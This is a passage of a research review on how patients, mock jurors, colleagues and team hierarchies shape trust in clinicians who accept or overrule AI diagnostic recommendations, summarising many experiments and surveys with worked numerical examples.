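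In some versions, the doctor left the choice entirely to the patient. In others, the doctor had been recommending the AI clinic to all patients for some time, and a nurse had already confirmed that appointments were available. This endorsement multiplied the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.05 to 1.50. If 45% of people would otherwise have chosen the AI clinic, the endorsement would raise that share to about 51%. When the doctor said that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists, the odds rose by a factor of 1.48, which would raise 45% to about 55%.

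The first effect may not be due to the doctor's opinion alone, because the endorsement also made the AI clinic the easy option. In the second case, the doctor's word came with a claim about scientific evidence, and people might have reacted similarly to the same claim in a leaflet. A promise that a trained counsellor at the AI clinic would listen to the patient for 45 minutes had about the same effect as the endorsement. These results support a modest effect of endorsement, but they don't suggest that a doctor can persuade most patients to use AI.

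Some versions also promised that the primary care doctor would explain the results and incorporate them into a final opinion. This made no significant difference to the choice. But the promise applied to the specialist's results as well as the AI's, so the finding doesn't show that patients are indifferent to human oversight.

The doctor who endorsed the AI was a generalist recommending it over a specialist, yet the endorsement still had some effect. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Robertson and colleagues first interviewed 24 patients, who most often named their primary care doctor as the main influence on a past medical decision. Nearly all said they would rely heavily on their physicians when deciding whether to use AI. A patient may therefore listen more to a junior doctor she knows than to a senior radiologist she has never met. Even so, most of the patients preferred an oncologist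 to an AI laboratory that the interviewer had described as more accurate.

### Whether the doctor appears to think independently

Endorsing an AI may lower the public's opinion of the doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, found that 1,276 adults thought less of a physician after any mention of AI use. The average rating for competence was 3.85 without AI and 3.66 when the physician used it for diagnosis, and the average for trustworthiness was 3.88 and 3.62, respectively. Even using AI for administrative work lowered the ratings significantly.

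The radiologist in Madanay's experiment suffered no such loss from agreeing with an AI. This may be because the report gave the radiologist's own measurement next to the AI's, so participants could see that the radiologist had formed an opinion. Participants who are told only that a physician used AI can't tell whether the physician also thought about the case.

Two German experiments support this explanation. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features in the images and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In the second, with 570 people, a suggested diagnosis reduced trust when the doctor looked at the images and the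 AI's output together, but not when the doctor assessed the images first. In their comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion could bias the doctor.

The experiments with planted errors in eardrum images and mammograms showed that this worry is justified. The worry also means that lay people have some grasp of why an acceptance can be uninformative. But Schaffernak and colleagues deliberately didn't tell participants whether the doctor and the AI agreed, so we don't know whether confirmation by an independent doctor would have made them believe the AI's diagnosis more. They also found no significant effect on whether people intended to follow the doctor's advice.

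Patients might take a senior doctor's agreement with the software more seriously if they think she is less likely to copy it. But the hospital could also get this effect with a radiologist of any rank by recording that she read the scan before seeing the software's flag.

### What patients say they would do in a conflict

Surveys that ask patients directly about disagreements between a physician and an AI give a very different impression from Madanay's experiment. For *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (2021), Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues surveyed 229 patients awaiting a CT or MRI scan at a hospital in Cologne in early 2020. If a physician and an AI disagreed about a diagnosis, 67% wanted to follow the physician and under 3% wanted to follow the AI. Another 24% were undecided and 6% didn't answer. The paper's summary reports that 96% preferred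 the physician, but that figure leaves out everyone who didn't choose a side. Lennartz and colleagues also cite a survey of Chinese cancer patients, 89% of whom would follow the physician's diagnosis.

*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a newer American survey of 524 adults, still found a strong preference for doctors. When asked which way of making a difficult diagnosis they trusted most, 63% chose a physician alone and 27% a physician who then consulted AI. Only 8% chose an AI diagnosis that a physician checked, which is what hospitals usually mean by human oversight.

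It is doubtful that Madanay's 52% means people now trust AI more than they did in 2020, given the results of the newer survey and the very different questions. A patient who hears of a conflict in general terms may imagine a doctor rightly overruling a machine's strange advice. Madanay's participants read about a specific nodule, with a measurement and a risk of cancer, and the AI's advice was more cautious than the physician's. If people in Cologne had been asked whether to ignore an AI's cancer warning because a physician thought the risk was low, fewer might have sided with the physician.

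The Cologne patients also said AI was less acceptable for severe diseases than for mild ones. Robertson and colleagues found no significant difference between leukaemia and sleep apnoea, and in Madanay's experiment about half the participants acted on an AI's warning of possible cancer. People may dislike the idea of leaving a serious diagnosis to AI but still not want to ignore its warning.

Patients may also find AI advice convincing, whatever they say about AI in general. Digital Health Insights describes research in which people rated AI-written medical advice as valid and trustworthy even when it contained clear factual mistakes. They said they would follow it about as often as a physician's advice, or more often. People who can't spot such mistakes need a reviewer who can, but the reviewer then has to persuade them that advice they already believe is wrong.

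### Rank in imagined cases

None of these experiments varied the clinician's rank, so they cannot show whether patients give more weight to a specialist's rejection than to a resident's. Their results suggest conflicting predictions, depending on why people sided with the AI. If they doubted the radiologist's skill, a more senior radiologist should persuade some of them to wait. If they were afraid of missing a cancer, seniority should matter much less, since even an excellent specialist is sometimes wrong and a scan seems a minor inconvenience in return for certainty. Patients may also not know what a title such as "senior resident" means. An experiment would then have to explain it, which might make rank seem more important than it does in an ordinary report.

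Asking people to imagine being patients has other limits. They don't have to pay for the PET-CT, wait for the result, or live with their choice. Probably few of Madanay's participants would be sent for lung screening by a doctor, and the researchers expect that people at higher risk would find a radiologist's reassurance even harder to accept. A real patient could also phone the radiologist and ask why she disagreed with the software, and a good reason would probably reassure most people more than her title would.

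Researchers can also learn little from imagined cases about how opinions change over time. Madanay's participants never found out whether the radiologist or the software was right. A real patient whose next scan shows that the spot was only a vessel may think better of the radiologist and worse of the software.

Adding a resident, a specialist and an AI-only baseline to Madanay's experiment would be fairly easy. With about 390 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between the resident and specialist groups in the share of people who still chose PET-CT. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, it would need about 1,560 people in each group.

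## Experiments with jurors and colleagues who judge the reviewer

A patient who loses confidence in a radiologist can go elsewhere, but a jury can find the radiologist liable for damages, and colleagues can stop referring patients to her. A radiologist who expects either penalty may change which AI flags she rejects. The conclusion she sends to the lung physician would then reflect her fear of blame as well as her view of the scan.

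### Jurors who know that the AI was right

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues measured the legal penalty in a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, described in AuntMinnie's trade-press report *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* The researchers asked members of the public to act as jurors. In one group, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. Answering "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

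Each case had five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either missed the abnormality too or caught it, and participants either were or were not told the AI's error rate. The AI that missed the abnormality had a false omission rate of 1%, so one in a hundred of its all-clear results was wrong. The AI that caught it had a false discovery rate of 50%, so half of its flags were false alarms.

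| What participants read | Sided with the plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it; half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had caught the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of jurors siding with the plaintiff was 17 percentage points higher in the brain case and 14 points higher in the cancer case than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share was not statistically significantly lower than with no AI. Unless jurors hear about error rates, disagreeing with a correct AI hurts a radiologist's defense more than agreeing with an incorrect one helps it.

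Learning that half of the AI's flags were false reduced support for the plaintiff by 24 points in the brain case but by only 6 in the cancer case. With about 136 people in each cancer group, a 6-point difference could easily be due to chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect" and sympathise more with the radiologist once they know it makes mistakes.

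The error rate doesn't change the fact that this flag was right, but it matters to whether a careful radiologist could have rejected it. If half of all flags are false, the specialist in the invented example is right in 92% of her rejections. A jury would only hear a case from the other 8%, because nobody sues over a flag that a radiologist was right to reject.

In a second experiment, the same group again used a brain bleed case but changed how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes the case 282 mock jurors read, in which an AI correctly flagged a patient's brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the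 scan before and after seeing the AI's output and missed the bleed both times.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the study's preprint, reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. The second figure is close to the result for a radiologist who had no AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

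The double reading combined a second look with an opinion formed before the flag appeared, so the experiment can't show which of the two impressed the jurors. There is some reason to think it was the early opinion, because in the German experiment an eye doctor kept people's trust by assessing the images first.

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI has such serious consequences for radiologists that they have an incentive to avoid it, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. Two radiologists mentioned legal worries in the aneurysm study, which supports this.

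### Medical experts and treatment advice

In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Participants read a story in which an AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. The patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

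The average rating was 5.77 for a doctor who accepted standard advice and 3.87 for one who rejected it. But the doctor who rejected standard advice also gave a very unusual dose, so the 1.9-point difference may reflect the rejection, the dose or both. The table separates the two by grouping ratings by the dose the patient received. It covers the original study and a repeat, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), which added the German public and 248 German physicians.

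| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the AI's agreement raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points at either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. In the 2023 American sample, the increases were 0.42 and 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues regard this as a successful replication, and the four ratings are in the same order. But disagreeing with the AI lowered the doctor's rating only about a third as much as in 2020. Americans may have become less impressed by AI in those three years, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds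 of people.

The German physicians matter most for comparing jurors with colleagues. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judge appoints, so the researchers asked the physicians to judge the case in that role. They were more lenient than the public overall, but they still judged the doctor an average of 0.50 points more favorably if the AI had agreed. That effect is about the same as among Americans in 2023 and larger than the 0.19 points among the German public. The physicians all worked at academic hospitals and may have had less experience of malpractice cases than real court experts.

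In these stories, a doctor who followed the AI's advice and gave a dose that harmed the patient got better ratings than one who gave the same dose against its advice. Neither study had a version without AI, so the ratings don't show whether accepting the advice helps a doctor or rejecting it hurts her. Bernstein's results, which include that baseline, suggest that the difference comes mostly from the harm of rejecting it.

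### Colleagues who judge before the outcome is known

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, surveyed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital group. They all read about a doctor who assessed a patient with diabetes and recommended a new drug. In one version, the doctor did not use AI. In another, the doctor relied mainly on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In a third, the doctor used it only to verify the decision.

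| The doctor's use of generative AI | Clinical skill (1 to 7) | Competence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The skill score averages the clinicians' answers about how well the doctor managed the patient and whether the new drug was appropriate. The two answers were closely correlated (0.86), so the clinicians probably thought less of the recommendation itself when AI had contributed to it, even though the drug was the same in every version. Their opinion of generative AI hardly depended on which version they read. On average, they gave it 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, for its usefulness in making an assessment accurate.

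Yang and colleagues invited about 4,000 clinicians at a single health system, and the few who answered may not be typical. They rated doctors lower for relying on AI. No version of the experiment had the doctor consult the AI and then overrule it, so the study can't show whether colleagues would admire a doctor for rejecting its advice.

Similar penalties exist outside medicine. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people and found that workers who use AI expect others to judge them less competent and less motivated, and that others do judge them that way. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers judged the same code, and those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower.

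The penalty may disappear once everyone uses AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of it among 447 Microsoft engineers, 98% of whom used AI to write code. The paper also cites research at a Chinese technology company, where the penalty came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Yang's survey dates from late summer 2024, so clinicians at Johns Hopkins may have become more tolerant since.

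### What workers do when others can see their reliance on AI

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether the fear of such a penalty changes behaviour. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories. For each image, workers chose a category, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. A human resources specialist would score the workers, and a good score improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while the rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

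| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when worker and AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers gave up accuracy to look less dependent, even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be at the same AI-assisted task. Their fear of being marked down for switching had some basis. When Almog later asked 93 of the rehired workers to score one another's records, they took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of switching and added 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy. Penalizing switches could be partly sensible, because someone who reached the same accuracy with fewer of them was probably better without help.

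The extra rejections were no better than random. Almog took the results of workers whose switching was hidden and reversed 14% of their switches at random. With those reversals, the AI's improvement to their accuracy was 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points for workers whose switching was visible.

Such rejections make a reviewer's verdict less informative. Suppose that, to look independent, the specialist in the invented example randomly rejects one in twenty of the recommendations she would otherwise have accepted. The chance that a recommendation she rejects is wrong would fall from 39% to 25%.

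### Two penalties that pull in opposite directions

Colleagues penalise a doctor for relying on AI, while jurors penalise her for overruling an AI that proves right. Knowledge of the outcome explains this difference better than medical training does, since the German physicians also marked doctors down for rejecting the AI's advice. The jurors and the German physicians knew that the patient had come to harm, whereas Yang's clinicians were judging a routine decision with no known bad outcome. The same colleague might admire a radiologist's independence from AI, then blame her for it if the spot turns out to be cancer.

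The two penalties would also change how strongly her rejections suggest an AI error. A wish to look independent adds poor rejections, which makes each one weaker evidence of an error. Fear of a lawsuit makes each remaining one stronger evidence if it mainly removes doubtful rejections. The lung physician can't tell from the record which has happened.

The evidence for the first effect is better, because Almog observed people doing paid work, while Bernstein and colleagues measured jurors' decisions, not how radiologists respond to legal risk. A radiologist's colleagues also see her verdicts every day, while most of her rejections will never lead to a lawsuit. But a freelancer sorting blurred images has much less to lose from a mistake than a doctor does, so legal pressure could still be the stronger effect in a hospital.

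Doctors may reduce both penalties by forming their own opinion before they consult the AI. Clinicians in Yang's study rated the doctor who used AI to verify their own judgment 1.2 points higher than the one who relied on it, and mock jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist who had read the scan before consulting the AI.

### Whether juniors and seniors face the same penalties

Neither Bernstein nor Yang varied the doctor's rank, so any difference between a resident and a consultant must be inferred from other research. The Microsoft experiment comes closest because it varied both rank and AI use. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, with labels describing the author as either a Level 1 Engineer, the lowest grade, or a much more senior Principal Engineer. A message also stated whether the author had used AI.

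Reviewers rated the same code about 0.15 standard deviations lower when its author was labeled junior, and rated the author's competence about 0.18 lower. Using AI made no detectable difference for either rank, although testing whether rank changes the effect of AI requires a larger sample than testing either effect alone. Rank did not affect how many comments reviewers made or whether they would recommend hiring the author. As in Gaube's first experiment with physicians, the label affected people's ratings more clearly than their actions.

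This is evidence that rank can change opinions of the work as well as of the person who did it. If the lung physician reacts like the engineers, she will think slightly less of a resident's report than of an identical one by a specialist. But the engineers were judging code that they could read, and none of the code's authors had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. When Butler and colleagues asked participants for the author's level, only 48% of the answers matched the label. The researchers think many participants based their answers on how good the code seemed. If people had instead overlooked the label, its effect on those who noticed it would be larger than the averages suggest.

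Senior people have presumably earned some of their advantage. In a study of more than two million code reviews at Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of facing strong resistance than junior ones. Butler and colleagues estimate very roughly that bias could account for a third of that difference. The rest might reflect better code or different kinds of work.

Research on whether seniority protects people who use AI is inconsistent. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), on freelance work, cites studies in which novices suffered a larger penalty, while experienced workers could sometimes present their use of AI as a sign of sophistication. Among the 1,026 engineers, however, the penalty was larger for older workers. Reif told PsyPost, in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that her team had expected a difference between employees aged about 25 and those over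 40 but did not find one. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Penalty*, found across 13 studies that people reduced the pay of workers who used AI, whatever the worker's status. These findings do not support a confident claim that relying on AI harms a consultant's reputation less than a resident's.

Almog's experiment gives another reason for doubt. He told some workers that the specialist already knew they had a strong record on Upwork, which should have made them worry less about seeming dependent on AI. They avoided the AI's answers just as much as the others did, whether they had a long or short history on the platform. Some said the specialist would now expect more of them, and they tried to meet those expectations by using AI less. A consultant with a strong reputation might also feel she has to show she doesn't need the software, but this is a guess about doctors based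 on how freelancers behaved.

Being a trainee may be a disadvantage in court. *Residents Aren't Real Doctors* (2013), a blog post by Jury Impact, a firm that advises lawyers on juries, reports that the firm's focus groups sided with the plaintiff in 58.8% of cases that involved a resident or fellow and in 37.8% of other cases. Participants called residents "students" and "rookies", and often thought that an experienced doctor might have decided differently. But the cases differed, so the care may have been worse in those with trainees. The firm also sells advice on how to deal with the problem.

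The law doesn't consistently treat juniors more harshly or more leniently. CRICO's *Standards for Residents Same as Senior Physicians* reports that Rhode Island's supreme court held residents to the same standard as fully qualified doctors in *Baccari v. Donat*. According to The Hospitalist, American courts are split, and some apply a lower standard to trainees.

If jurors do distrust trainees, they could blame a resident who wrongly rejects a flag both for overruling the AI and for being inexperienced, which would make her more cautious about rejecting flags. American plaintiffs also regularly sue residents together with their supervisors, so supervisors have a reason to discourage rejections too. A resident may therefore accept a flag more because of her supervisor's caution than because of her own reading of the scan.

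## Hierarchy in clinical teams and small groups

An authority gradient is a difference in power that makes a junior reluctant to contradict a senior. For example, a resident might accept a flag because her supervisor would want her to. The gradient can also lead an observer to act on a verdict she privately doubts. Most of the experiments so far couldn't detect this, because participants judged strangers who had no power over them.

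### What junior doctors say about consultants

Choi, Mhaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Medical residents’ perceptions of group biases in medical decision making*, interviewed 16 internal medicine residents in Qatar about team decisions that had gone badly. Most described a process that started with the consultant and gave them few chances to object. "The decision is made by the most senior member of the team," one said. When asked about groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group keep their opinions to themselves, only two residents had trouble recalling a case. In every case recalled, the residents had gone along with the consultant.

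The residents had different reasons for staying silent. One wanted peace of mind, another said that nobody takes a first-year resident's ideas seriously, and a third said that ward rounds leave no time to argue. An observer therefore can't treat silence as agreement. A resident who says nothing when a consultant dismisses a flag may agree with the consultant, or may just have other patients to see. Some residents said that certain consultants did want to hear from juniors. The interviews began with decisions that had gone badly, so they can't show how common such consultants are.

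In an Australian study, *Integrating training in evidence-based medicine and shared decision-making*, Simons, Fisher and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 junior doctors who had taken a course on using research evidence and involving patients in decisions, and 10 consultants who supervised junior doctors at the same private hospital. The juniors thought highly of research evidence, while the consultants had mixed views and often preferred to rely on experience or on colleagues. Juniors said the medical hierarchy was a significant barrier to practising what they had learned, although supportive consultants made it easier. Five of the 12 "juniors" had already completed their specialist training, so the hierarchy isn't a problem only for beginners.

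Neither study was about AI. The closest parallel is between an AI recommendation and a published trial, since both are evidence that doesn't come from the consultant. A junior who can't interest a consultant in a trial may do no better with an AI recommendation, although the recommendation at least concerns the patient they are both treating.

### When one doctor decides and another clicks

The person recorded as overriding an alert may not be the one who decided what to prescribe. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched 18 prescribers on three heart wards at a London hospital in 2016 for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*. On ward rounds, senior doctors generally decided what to prescribe, while juniors or nurses entered the orders and saw the computer's alerts. Prescribers overrode 45 of 56 alerts (80%) on ward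 rounds and 32 of 63 (51%) at other times.

Lack of time, rather than fear of the consultant, was probably the main reason for that difference. Most of it came from one alert, a prompt to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. Prescribers overrode it 14 times out of 15 on ward rounds but only 6 times out of 19 elsewhere, because they had no time to fill in the form before the round moved on. For reminders to review antibiotics, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The alerts followed simple rules and didn't involve AI.

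The division of labour still matters for anyone who reads the record later. Bell and colleagues point out that senior doctors are often unaware of the alerts their decisions trigger. If a hospital's AI recommendations appeared in the same way, a record might show that a resident had rejected a recommendation when the resident had only carried out the order of a consultant who never saw the recommendation. An observer who knew that a consultant was behind the decision might then give the rejection extra weight, although it reflected no judgement of the AI.

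### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what doctors do when they can ask a senior for help. The researchers built a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each of 38 intensive care doctors saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation that the researchers had written and presented as the output of an AI. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe because the doses were extremely high or low.

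Before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, doctors said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. They wanted another opinion 40% of the time before seeing the recommendation, 57% after seeing an unsafe one and 36% after seeing a safe one. Doctors also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

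| | Juniors (under 5 years in intensive care) | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for another opinion | 70% | 28% |
| Stopped unsafe advice | 79% | 83% |
| Stopped unsafe advice or asked for another opinion | 94% | 91% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Juniors were about as good as seniors at stopping unsafe advice, but they were much more likely to want a second opinion. In many of the cases where they wanted one, a real hospital would record the senior's verdict, whatever the junior had thought.

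The experiment did not continue past a doctor's request for help, so no senior answered one. According to the study's abstract, doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations, but that figure counts every request for help as a rejection, on the assumption that a senior would have rejected the recommendation. That assumption is optimistic, because the seniors in the experiment missed about one unsafe recommendation in six.

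Suppose juniors ask for help in 70% of unsafe cases, the senior's decision always stands, and the senior stops unsafe advice 83% of the time. The senior would stop 58% of all unsafe recommendations, and juniors would stop another 24% without asking anyone, for a total of 82%. That is well below the 94% in the table and only slightly above the 79% that juniors stopped by themselves, because a senior with the final say can also reverse a junior's correct rejection. A senior who listened to the junior's reasons first would probably do better.

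Doctors were about 1.6 times as likely to want another opinion when the AI's advice was unsafe as when it was safe, compared with 2.9 times as likely to stop it. An observer who hears that a resident called for help after seeing the advice should therefore be slightly more suspicious of it. She won't hear about the call if the record contains only the consultant's final decision.

After each doctor had decided about one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse in the experiment made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the advice to accepting it. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. A nurse normally has less authority over prescribing than a doctor, so this is a mild test of social pressure. Juniors might have given in more often to a consultant who used the same script.

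### Three seniors and one junior

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created an authority gradient among strangers. They put 96 Korean adults into 24 groups of four and randomly made three members of each group seniors and one a junior. The groups discussed in an online chat whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The researchers told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice. Juniors also believed that the seniors would decide whether to give them a bonus.

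The setup was meant to produce compliance, the psychologist Herbert Kelman's term for going along with others, without changing one's mind, to gain a reward or avoid trouble. It resembled a workplace in at least one respect, since juniors felt much less safe speaking up than seniors did. The groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

That figure doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the seniors also outnumbered the junior three to one. Four people of equal rank who split three to one would probably also side with the majority most of the time, and the experiment had no such groups for comparison. Neither choice had a correct answer, so the results can't show whether following the seniors made the groups' decisions worse.

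Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, a language model posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this feature.

| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's messages |
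|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Counterarguments from the AI made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied. One junior was relieved not to be the only person who disagreed. Having the AI relay the junior's own messages had the opposite effect. Juniors typed more, although the increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They then watched the seniors dismiss their arguments. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. It is unclear how much of this was due to the AI's name on the message, because no group saw the same argument under the junior's name.

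*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes the same 96 people and adds that the seniors' preferences prevailed in 80% of cases across all conditions, so neither kind of AI was enough to change the outcome, though 12 decisions with each kind are too few to rule out a fairly large effect. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), also appears to draw on this experiment. It reports on 48 people in 12 groups, whose juniors gave exactly the same average rating for safety with AI counterarguments (4.08), with the same standard deviation (2.15). The three papers should therefore count as one experiment.

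The juniors' ratings of the AI come closest to showing how a senior's verdict affects opinions of AI advice. They rated its fairness at 5.58 out of 7 when it only made its own counterarguments and at 4.00 when it also relayed their messages, a significant difference. Their ratings of its quality fell from 4.00 to 3.17, which wasn't significant. Juniors may have given lower ratings because they had watched seniors dismiss the AI, or because of faults in the relay. They complained that they had to wait eight messages for the AI to speak, and one said that it had made an idea sound too formal.

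An equal vote may not give an AI equal influence. In *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), ten pairs of English teachers each formed a committee with an AI to rank three student essays. The AI could speak and vote like the teachers, so it could decide the outcome when they disagreed. The teachers valued its opinion but treated it as secondary, mainly because it couldn't follow the discussion or take their arguments into account. The teachers had no ranks, so their response probably reflects the AI's inflexibility more than any junior status.

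### Senior support as a condition for trust

Hospital staff often judge a tool by what their superiors think of it. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers. A senior oncology nurse said that she couldn't evaluate an algorithm herself and that her trust depended on "whether the people responsible for this hospital trust it". A senior cardiologist first wanted evidence that the software worked on the hospital's own patients.

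The nurse was talking about general approval of a tool. She might trust software the hospital had approved and still accept a consultant's judgement that it was wrong about one patient. If approval came with a promise that consultants would catch the software's mistakes, a rejection could even reassure her that this safeguard was working. Many interviewees were also imagining future AI, so their answers are better evidence of what they think they would need than of what changes their minds in practice.

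*Clinical experience and perception of risk affect the acceptance and trust* (Schulz, Kee and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found that support from senior clinicians is a factor in whether doctors trust AI. The same research found that some seniors hesitate to encourage juniors to use AI because they fear juniors will stop thinking for themselves. A junior could easily mistake that hesitation for doubt about the software's accuracy.

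In a survey of 319 specialists in digestive diseases across the Asia-Pacific region, doctors with less than five years in the specialty rated the risks of AI at 4.58 out of 7. The rating fell steadily with experience, to 3.51 among those with more than twenty years. More experienced doctors were also slightly more willing to accept AI, but only if they thought its risks were low. Much of the research on expertise found the opposite, that experts trust AI less than juniors do. An observer therefore can't assume that a consultant who rejects an AI recommendation has a general dislike of software, especially in a department whose seniors like AI more than its juniors do.

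The survey also asked doctors whether they would fully believe a colleague who told them about an AI application or have doubts. The question did not give the colleague's rank, so it did not test how seniority affects belief in AI.

### When an override needs a supervisor's approval

Some organisations build hierarchy into their software. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. If any child scored 18 or higher for risk of removal from home, the tool labelled the report "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

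A software fault later let researchers study what workers did when the score was wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the ones it did show. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it, so this requirement didn't prevent useful rejections. They knew what the caller had said and could look through the family's records, which probably helped them notice when a score didn't fit. Most of the errors were small, though, so the finding may not apply to a tool that is badly wrong.

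When a worker closed a case despite the label, the decision reflected two people's judgement, because the worker had to ask and the supervisor had to agree. How much an observer should infer from such a rejection depends on what the supervisor did before agreeing. In the invented example, the junior wants to reject 200 wrong recommendations and 1,900 right ones. Suppose the junior needs the specialist's approval, and the specialist examines each request as a new case and makes mistakes independently of the junior. The specialist would approve 120 of the justified rejections and 95 of the mistaken ones.

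| Who rejected the recommendation | Chance that the AI was wrong | AI errors caught, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 10% | 200 |
| Specialist alone | 39% | 300 |
| Junior, with approval after a fresh check | 56% | 120 |
| Junior, with automatic approval | 10% | 200 |

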